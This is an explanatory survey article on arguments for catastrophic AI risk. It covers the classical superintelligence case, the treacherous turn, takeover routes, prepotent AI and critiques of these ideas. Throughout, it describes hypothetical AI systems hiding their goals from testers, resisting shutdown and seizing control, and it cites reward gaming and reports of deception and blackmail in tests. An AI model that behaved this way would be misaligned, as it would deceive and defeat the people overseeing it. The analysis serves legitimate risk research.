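# Arguments for Catastrophic AI Risk That Do Not Assume Superhuman Ability

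## Why did the first arguments assume a superhuman AI?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause worldwide harm, up to and including human extinction. In the best-known early argument for this risk, the classical case, a single superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would probably take control from humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form between 2006 and 2014. From about 2016, other writers put forward arguments with different starting points, such as large populations of human-level AIs or people who misuse the technology. These later arguments drop or weaken the classical case's assumption that the AI is far more capable than any human.

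The word "catastrophic" covers two kinds of outcome. A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity could recover, as it might from a very severe pandemic. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore count as existential even if most people lived through it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines the field of AI existential safety as covering any AI risk at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. The classical case is about existential catastrophe, and it assumes such a capable machine largely to explain why humanity would never recover.

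### The argument step by step

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently able machine could raise its own intelligence, that each gain would help it find the next, and that it would soon far surpass humans. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised only afterwards that matching such a machine's values to human ones would be a problem.

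Yudkowsky (2006) then described the danger at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that came out in a 2008 Oxford volume. He remarked in it that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Taken together, the two works give roughly this argument:

1. People will build AI that matches human general ability, and AI will then go far past that level, perhaps very quickly.
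2. The resulting system will pursue goals, in the sense that it steers events towards particular outcomes and finds new routes when something blocks the old ones.
3. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and developers do not know how to install the goals they intend.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, keep itself running and prevent changes to its goals.
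5. While the system is weak it does best by behaving well, so good behaviour in tests proves little.
6. The first system to pull ahead will gain a large enough lead to overpower everyone else, rival AIs included.
7. It will use that power for its own goal, and a world rearranged for that goal will probably have no room for people.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the argument to three claims: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems will take control of the future. The longer list is more useful here because each step has its own literature and weak points.

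Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent AI need not have good goals. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, whether those ends are kind, cruel or pointless. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that an AI able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate, reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

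The reply is fair, but orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. To argue that an actual machine would have a bad goal, the classical case relies on how hard it is to engineer a good one. Bales and colleagues give an example in which developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely.

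The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that almost any goal leads to the same intermediate aims. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it by paying for research assistants and computing power. It would also have a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't prove theorems while it is off. But the thesis may not hold for every aim usually listed. Peter Salib, as reported by Bales and colleagues, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. J. Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed aims and found good support for only some of them.

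*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it, and a fast takeoff leaves people little time to react. Yudkowsky explains how takeoff could be fast by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that one self-improvement triggers. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700 improvements, before the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.0006, the total grows without limit. The physicists in Chicago crossed the corresponding threshold for neutrons by adding one more layer to a pile they had built slowly and steadily. The analogy shows that steady effort can have a sudden result, but it does not provide a value of *k* for AI, and the speed of takeoff depends on that value.

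Bostrom calls the change from good behaviour to open conflict the *treacherous turn*. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two thresholds behind it: the point at which an AI could take what it wants by force, and the point at which it could resist being shut down or altered. Until an AI reaches these thresholds, cooperating serves its goal best, whatever the goal is, but after that it may not. An AI with bad goals could therefore look the same as one with good goals until it is capable enough for the difference to matter.

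Once past the thresholds, the leading system would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the whole world. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning that an AI project's chance of gaining one depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, which a faster takeoff widens. Even a rival whose own takeoff has begun may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The winner could then form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single agency able to solve all the world's major coordination problems. Yudkowsky's often-quoted version of the last step, in which the AI harms people, is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

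### What the assumption is for

An AI system has superhuman competence if it is well above the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and strategy. This competence supports four different steps in the classical argument, though the argument tends to present it as a single property of the machine. Removing any one of these steps weakens the argument in a different way.

Grace reports that in the historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its rivals. A lead of that size seldom lets anyone take over the world, because competitors copy the invention, buy it or catch up. It becomes decisive only if the leader's ability multiplies within that time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold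 rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. If no system makes such a jump, the conclusion that *one* system's goals decide the future fails, and many powerful systems would exist side by side. That might also end badly, but showing how would require a separate argument.

Concealment is a different ability. To carry out a treacherous turn, an AI must understand that people are testing it, work out what they hope to see, and avoid revealing mistakes over a long period. An AI that cannot do this shows its bad goal while its developers can still switch it off, so the claim that the warning comes too late fails. How much skill the AI needs depends on its overseers. An AI of middling ability might deceive careless overseers, while a brilliant one might fail against overseers with good tools for inspecting its internal workings. This step therefore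 requires the AI to be better at deceiving its particular overseers than they are at catching it, which is much less than superhuman competence.

Open conflict with humanity would demand the most ability from an AI. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI at the level of a human genius would be "not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius". He doubts that AI would stop there, mainly because nothing in physics rules out a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain. Such a mind would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds, which would give it some 19,500 years to plan in a single week. Yudkowsky imagines that it would use the time to find a way to molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, and would then no longer depend on human hands or factories. He presents this as one imaginable route and says that a cleverer mind would find a better one.

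Without this margin over human resistance, the takeover would fail. People might suffer terribly in the attempt, but they would regain control afterwards, so the result would be at most a global catastrophe. Bales and colleagues point out that AI systems could also come to power in two ways that do not require any one of them to be cleverer than people. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of systems could act together. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, as a military might hand over control of its drones.

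Superhuman ability also turns a small mistake in the goal into a fatal one. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would then treat that happiness as their own basic value. Yudkowsky suggested that if the learned category also included tiny pictures of smiling faces, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with them. A weak system with the same goal can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work perfectly during development. Hibbard disputed the comparison, and later replaced the proposal with one in which expressions of human agreement also shape what the machine learns. The general point does not depend on his design. If an AI cannot pursue its goal to such extremes, a slightly wrong goal produces flaws that the developer can notice and repair, so a nearly right goal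 is no longer as bad as a wrong one. Grace, among others, questions whether it is as bad even for superhuman systems.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Much of the later disagreement comes from using one word for three things.

In the classical case, "superhuman" describes one system that beats the best humans at nearly everything, though definitions vary widely. Grace uses the word for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the classical case, is about AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system only slightly better than the best human scientist would struggle with most of the four steps above, and certainly with defeating all human resistance.

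A collective can also be called superhuman if it outmatches humanity, even when none of its members outmatches a person. Bostrom recognised this in 2014. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* sets out his three forms of superintelligence: *speed* (a mind that does what a human does, only faster), *quality* (a mind that can do intellectual work humans cannot do in practice) and *collective* (many smaller minds working together). A collective does better on work that can be divided into parallel parts. Ten times as many people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a bit sooner, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. Companies and governments are such collectives, and they often act more slowly than their own members.

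The three forms differ in ways that matter for the argument about takeover, although Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually produce the others. A single system has one goal by definition, while a collective has to coordinate. Grace observes that AIs that together exceed all of humanity in ability may still not form a strategic unit, because different owners control different copies. Copies of one system might share a goal and so coordinate more easily than people do, but that depends on how they get their goals and who runs them, which their ability alone does not determine.

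Finally, a system can be superhuman in one narrow field. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, never eases off, and changes its plan at once when an opponent interferes with it. It threatens nobody, because its skill is limited to chess. The same skill at finding holes in computer security or designing viruses could threaten people. But such a system could not by itself hide its aims or outmanoeuvre governments. People would have to supply the purpose and most of the plan, so the danger would depend largely on who they were.

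### The classical case in 2025

Later writers have not replaced the original argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose subtitle is "why superhuman AI would kill us all". They argue that it doesn't matter who builds the machine or with what intentions. *The Problem*, which their institute, MIRI, published on its website that February and on the forum LessWrong in August, makes the same argument.

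MIRI's argument begins with the claim that human ability is not a limit for AI. In the game of Go, AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. The Go example is suggestive, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times, which is not possible for science or military command.

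MIRI then argues that a system that becomes competent also acquires goals. To finish a long task despite unexpected problems, a system must keep returning to its objective and work around whatever gets in the way. MIRI regards this as practically the same thing as having a goal, and it does not require human-like desires. The same mechanism that makes an AI treat a wall as an obstacle will make it treat a person's attempt to switch it off as one.

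The explanation of where the wrong goals come from has changed with the technology. In 2006 Yudkowsky could still hope for an AI whose engineers understood its design well enough to verify that its goals would stay stable. Developers now train large neural networks, which MIRI describes as "grown" rather than designed, and nobody can determine a network's goals by inspecting it. MIRI compares this training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI similar proxies for the goals its developers intended, and expects the proxies to diverge from those goals as the AI grows more capable. It adds that many of the problems will not appear in weaker systems, so developers must solve them on the first critical attempt.

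The proposed remedy has changed even more. In 2006 Yudkowsky wanted researchers to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one, and he did not favour legal limits on supercomputers for AI research. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response in the near term.

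## When did the arguments change, and why?

Most alternatives to the classical case date from 2016 or later, but one of their main ideas is older than the classical case. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that work faster than people can follow. He pointed out that machines often outperform people at a task "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". Operators may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, so although they could switch it off at any time, they would not know when they needed to.

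In Wiener's mild example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his severe example, a learning machine decides when to press the button in a "push-button war". It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may destroy the country while winning by the game's rules.

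This machine is superhuman only in speed, and it can do great harm because people have connected it to weapons. Wiener also feared cleverer machines, which he compared to an educated Greek slave who comes to dominate his less intelligent Roman master. Both lines of argument therefore appear in the same four-page article.

### Several routes instead of one chain

Critics had complained that the classical case relies on a series of events, each of which has to happen. The complaint has some force, because if each of the seven steps listed earlier had a 90% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all seven happening would be about 48%. The researcher Kaj Sotala began his revision of the classical case in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) by replying that the risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that several routes lead to disaster and any one of them is enough.

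Three of his four routes were still sudden. One was Good's intelligence explosion. In a *hardware overhang*, computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone has the right software, so the first program that works can run as thousands or millions of copies. In a *speed explosion*, an AI designs faster hardware, thinks faster on it, and so designs the next generation sooner. The fourth route was gradual, with employers replacing workers with machines because machines cost less, until AI systems run large parts of society.

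Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), questioned whether the AI has to be superintelligent. The classical case focuses on superintelligence because a superintelligent AI would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. Sotala called these abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrated on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI must be at them depends on the world's defences. Sotala added that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

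He also set a lower threshold for the outcome. A *major strategic advantage* is enough advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defined as serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. An AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, which Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires.

An AI might attack even when it expects to lose. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with poor odds. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many middling systems reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI also may not have to escape. Its owners might release it for profit or because they trust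 its values, or they might keep it formally confined but never dare to ignore its advice.

The desperate AIs are weaker than Bostrom's superintelligence, but they still have their own goals, form expectations about rivals and plan ahead. Sotala's argument therefore relaxes the assumption about ability much more than the assumption about agency. Its conclusion is also more modest, since ten million deaths would not be an existential catastrophe unless something worse followed.

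In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger still focused on human extinction or the end of civilisation, but looked for every level of AI that might cause it. They arranged several dozen scenarios in a grid by the AI's power and the source of the danger. The levels of power range from the narrow systems of the time to an AI that rules a galaxy. The sources of danger include human error, terrorism, a fault in the AI, and an arms race among many parties.

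One of Turchin and Denkenberger's narrow-AI scenarios is a computer virus that adapts to many kinds of hardware. It reads a victim's email and writes a plausible message, such as a note about the new version of an article, to persuade the next person to install the virus. Such a virus would do limited damage if there were few dangerous machines to infect, but they think it might cause human extinction in a world with billions of autonomous robots.

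The grid helps identify neglected scenarios, but it contains no probabilities, and some entries are little more than names. Turchin and Denkenberger also took their timeline from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. As in the classical case, they expected the danger to peak between the creation of the first self-improving AI and the point when one or more AIs gain global power.

### Services and structures

After Sotala questioned how capable the AI must be, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there would be a single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He started from the fact that AI systems perform tasks, and expected a growing collection of "comprehensive AI services", each with a bounded job. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples. Research and development also consists of tasks,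 so services could automate it and speed up their own improvement. The collection might then surpass people at nearly everything before anyone had built a single general agent.

Drexler still assumed superhuman ability, but spread across many systems that need not share a goal. His picture is mostly hopeful, and he meant it partly as advice on what to build. Burden agrees that a world of services looks safer, but reports the AI researcher Richard Ngo's reply that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. A general agent, once possible, might also be the better product. Language models soon gave Ngo's view some support, because one model could do many different jobs. Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted the facts quite well, though the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

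In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the situations technology creates could cause a disaster even if no single AI is trying to take over. Analysts at the time usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels cover only the last step in a longer chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added *structural risk*, which comes from incentives and relations between actors. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

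Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still debate it. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI fired a weapon.

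Structures also affect how people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, while their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

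This argument requires only modest ability. The nuclear case needs good enough data processing, and the car case needs an ordinary product under commercial pressure. However, the category is hard to define precisely because almost every accident has some incentive behind it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the category's boundaries are vague if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important.

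### What each argument gave up

By the spring of 2019, there were enough of these arguments to compare. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found three features in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the alignment problem as the source of the risk, a discontinuous jump in AI ability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

Both the decisive lead and the treacherous turn depend on the jump in capability. Without it, developers could also learn from trial and error, because weaker systems would fail visibly first. Tom Adamczewski then sorted the newer arguments by which features of the older ones they keep.

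| Argument | Is misalignment the source? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Is the result existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably |
| Christiano and Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse of AI | No | No | Rarely |
| War between great powers | No | No | Rarely |
| Erosion of values through competition | No | No | Rarely |

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argue that if AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, human values will gradually stop determining what happens. Their argument depends on a gap in ability between AI systems and people, whereas Bostrom's also depends on a gap between the leading AI and its nearest rival. The arguments in the last three rows of the table do not depend on misalignment, since an AI that does exactly what its user wants can still help a tyrant or unsettle a military balance.

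Adamczewski complained that writers had generally made the newer arguments in less detail than the old ones. It was also unclear which argument motivated the people working on AI risk. This matters because someone who fears a sudden jump should fund different work from someone who fears war between great powers, and a sceptic who refutes one argument may find that the listener believed another. In an online discussion of the post, one reader pointed out that he had missed people who think a sudden jump is unlikely but still worth preparing for.

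### The pressures behind the change

Doubts about the classical premises had been growing for some time. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a sceptical talk in 2018 that drew considerable attention. In a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that he had found the arguments convincing at first but now thought they relied too much on toy examples and loose concepts such as "general intelligence".

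Garfinkel mainly argued against the scenario in which a single system suddenly appears in a world much like today's. He thought it more natural to expect AI to take over more tasks each year. In that case, by the time one system could do everything a person can, other systems would already be outperforming people at most things. Developers would have seen small versions of the serious failures, and institutions would have had time to react. He granted that warning of a problem does not guarantee that it gets solved, and gave climate change as an example.

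He also attacked the inference behind instrumental convergence. Even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, he argued, that is little evidence about which goals developers will give it. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers reliably choose the one that has them all closed. Burden replies that a gradual process gives developers time to select against bad behaviour only if they can see it, and that skill at deception might arrive suddenly even if other abilities do not.

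In 2022, Grace questioned what it means for an AI to have a goal. An AI that always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success is frightening because it has a reason to control everything, but most useful systems may be nothing like that. Goals can be pursued to different degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a better one might also work the windows, and only the most extreme machine would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Buyers have a reason to choose machines well short of that extreme, since few people can state their wishes exactly enough to want them pursued that far.

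Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be fatal. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving just one value out of an AI's goals, such as the dislike of boredom, might make the future worthless. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory may do that, but programs that learn from many photographs almost never do. She allows for one serious exception, an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

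Writers were also coming to expect more gradual progress in AI. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually precedes any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. A historical study by the research group AI Impacts found that sudden leaps in technology are rare. Burden accepts this evidence but thinks it barely weakens the argument for risk, because writers had by then described plausible disasters that did not require a sudden leap.

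Then, in 2020, OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, which could add numbers, summarise texts and write essays when given only instructions or a few examples, but it was unreliable. In 2023, Burden still described such models as inconsistent in their reasoning, often biased and not much use for practical tasks. The classical case had treated general intelligence and great competence as arriving more or less together, but GPT-3 had a good deal of general intelligence and little competence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that existing systems belonged in the discussion of existential risk. Many writers also came to prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to an AI system's effects on the world instead of its level of intelligence.

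Neither language models nor Grace's essay can have started the change, because Sotala published in 2016 and Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The early changes came from dissatisfaction with a single long chain of argument and from doubts about sudden jumps. Language models later made the alternatives easier for everyone else to take seriously.

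### A change of mind or of emphasis?

Ngo had compiled his own list of the arguments for AI safety. In an online exchange in 2019, he suggested that people who keep their conclusion but replace their reasons for it may be reasoning towards what they already want to believe. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, thought this was unfair. He said that many of the "new" worries had been there from the start, but people had not written them up clearly. Some early writers, including Dai, had wanted a singleton partly because they thought a world of many competing powers might end badly whatever anyone did.

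Ngo gave three possible explanations for the change. Newcomers might have joined the field because of the old arguments and then formed different views. The original proponents might have changed their minds, or they might have believed several things all along and stressed only some of them. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of the field. Dai replied that even an important field would see some turnover in its arguments, so only an unexpected amount should count as evidence. Ngo already held this view. He had found more change than he expected and had downgraded the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

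Another participant thought the change was mainly one of emphasis and attributed it to technical success with narrow AI, which had made it easier to imagine engineers building every dangerous component directly. People no longer needed to assume an intelligence explosion to explain where the components would come from.

Shah, commenting on Adamczewski's post, was less concerned with the history. He was not reassured by the claim that developers would fix misalignment while systems were still weak, since they might notice the fault, fail to fix it, and keep using the system because it was useful enough. Still, he expected people to cope in the end, mostly out of a general faith in humanity. He was most persuaded by the argument that AI will have very large effects and that it is worth trying to make them good.

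A survey from the following year gives some evidence on whether individuals had changed their minds. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation. One scenario was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two others, from a 2019 essay by Christiano, were AI systems that pursue easily measured goals and AI systems that seek influence. The remaining named scenarios were war and misuse.

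The median estimates for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median at 20%. Many of the other scenarios that respondents described had never appeared in public. When Clarke and his colleagues added up each person's figures for the three scenarios about misaligned AI, the median total was 50%. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a figure of 70% or more. They also reported low confidence, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

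69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since their first year in the field, so the change was not only one of emphasis. But the estimates were shares of a fixed total, and Clarke and colleagues point out that people may have lowered this one because other disasters seemed likely to happen first, not because they had come to doubt the premises. The survey also covered only people who already worked on the problem, and it did not estimate how likely any catastrophe is.

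### A list from the head of an AI company

The companies that build AI have since begun to list several routes to catastrophe too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out five kinds of risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working at many times human speed. The country might turn hostile, terrorists might hire its people, or a dictator might own it. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world by changing it so fast.

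Amodei rejects the strong form of the classical power-seeking argument, which holds that training on many different tasks inevitably teaches an AI to seek power. He says its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for definitive proof. The argument also assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but his company's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mainly to select among these.

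Amodei accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the argument. AI systems already behave in ways nobody intended, including deception and blackmail in tests. He argues that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable. Even without a desire for power, a model might absorb the plots of science-fiction stories about rebellious machines, or conclude from texts on ethics that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. Amodei thinks misalignment is a real risk, but he denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable.

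He is therefore much closer to the critics than to MIRI on where bad goals would come from. His assumptions about AI ability have hardly changed. The imagined country is superhuman by definition, and all five of his risks begin with it.

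## What is prepotent AI, and does it avoid the assumption?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) try to describe the danger of AI by what a system would do to the world, whatever its level of intelligence. They call an AI *prepotent* if it would transform the Earth and humanity could not stop it. They argue that AI does not have to reach human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence, to put human survival at risk. Most of the report covers 29 research topics, with the aim of getting computer scientists to consider human extinction when choosing what to work on.

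### A definition by effects

An AI is prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. Altering the change to make it less harmful does not count as stopping it.

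The condition about agreement is hard to meet. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch thought that people could probably give up electricity if everyone decided to, though it would be very difficult. He also thought that people could still halt climate change if they all agreed to. A technology is therefore not necessarily prepotent just because it does great damage and governments fail to restrain it.

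Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, regardless of who built them or whether they cooperate. Critch suggests that all the self-driving cars in the world could count as one system. A group of programs could therefore be prepotent even if none of them was remarkable alone, whereas the classical case requires a single leading system.

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, because transformative AI only has to meet roughly the first condition. Critch's example of AI that is transformative but not prepotent is a robot salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. It would upend energy politics, but people could stop it by not answering the door. *Misaligned prepotent AI* is prepotent AI that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans. An unstoppable system that built schools and hospitals everywhere and looked after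 people forever would be prepotent but not misaligned.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" uses "misaligned" in an unusually narrow sense, to describe AI that would lead to human extinction. An AI that kept everyone alive under a permanent tyranny would not qualify, although many people would call that an existential catastrophe. The paper uses extinction as the threshold because people can more easily agree on what it is. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he would have preferred the word "unsurvivable", but some test readers liked the familiar term better. The paper also sets aside cases in which humanity could have saved itself at every stage but never did, so its main category excludes pure failures of cooperation.

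A system can become prepotent after its release. Suppose one group deploys an AI that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. An AI might also become unsurvivable without changing at all, if a war destroyed much of humanity's capacity to respond. Prepotence therefore depends on the strength of human defences as well as on the AI, as Sotala had said of his crucial capabilities.

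### Three capabilities

Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any one of which might make an AI prepotent. Critch says all three could occur without general superintelligence.

A system has *technological autonomy* if it outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. Critch pictures a factory that builds more factories, does its own science and invents its own materials. It could spread as human industry has, with people as unable to resist as wild animals are now. It might also build weapons to defend itself and aim nuclear missiles at people who wanted to shut it down.

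This is a superhuman ability by any ordinary standard. The requirement is narrower than Bostrom's for superintelligence, since a technologically autonomous system could be socially inept. But it is higher in one respect, since the system has to outperform the best researchers as a group, not just individually. Research and industry on such a scale also involve a great deal of planning, so this route keeps most of what the classical case assumed.

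*Replication speed* is the ability to make copies and consume the Earth's resources faster than civilisation can intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that kills a large animal as a side effect of breaking down its cells for material to make more viruses. The virus only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and need not be more intelligent than its host in any general sense.

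The comparison shows that something with no intelligence can destroy something with a lot of it, but it applies less well to humanity. A virus can kill an animal without killing its species, and humanity is more like the species, because people live far apart and the survivors of an attack can work out what is happening. Critch makes a similar point when he discusses off switches, saying that if half of humanity died and the other half could notice and act, the survivors would quite likely do something about it.

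A virus also copies itself using machinery already inside its victim's cells. A physical replicator would have to bring or build its own, and Critch says this may be a question of nanotechnology. Someone would have to invent that technology. If only a technologically autonomous AI could do so, the replicator itself could be stupid, but the argument would still assume a designer with superhuman ability. Critch finds replication less plausible than technological autonomy, though he has no strong opinion.

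Tests of existing AI involve a much easier task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure how well AI systems can replicate on their own, which here means copying software to new computers. Even a model that did this perfectly would spread only to machines that people had built and supplied with power.

The remaining capability is *social acumen*, enough skill at manipulation to make nations give up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger's historical example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's words during political unrest. Critch imagines an AI that wins public office with its speeches and then brokers deals between countries until nobody can easily oppose its plans. When people try to unite against it, it divides them again with threats and offers.

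Hitler's skill as a speaker was within the human range, so his example is good evidence that an enormous atrocity does not require superhuman persuasion. But other countries defeated his regime. To be unstoppable, an AI would need a further advantage, such as greater skill or a presence in every government at once. Critch's scenario also fits the definition awkwardly. The definition requires that people could not stop the AI even if they all agreed to, but if the AI's only power is to keep them divided, they could stop it by agreeing. The AI becomes prepotent only when nations have handed over enough resources for it to resist them even when they are united.

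### Why unstoppable change would probably be fatal

In the classical case, an AI harms people because it pursues a goal and people are in the way. Critch and Krueger wanted to rely less on this reasoning because it seems to assume that the AI behaves somewhat like a rational agent, so they offer the *human fragility argument*. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and radiation levels. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent AI that transformed the whole planet might upset any of the conditions humans need, and by definition nobody could undo the change.

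Each disaster is unlikely, but there are many, and one would be enough to kill everyone. As an invented example, if human survival depended on 20 conditions and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 would hold would be only about 36%. Critch and Krueger compare the world left by an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which humans could not live on. They conclude that a prepotent AI would probably kill everyone unless people had worked to make it safe.

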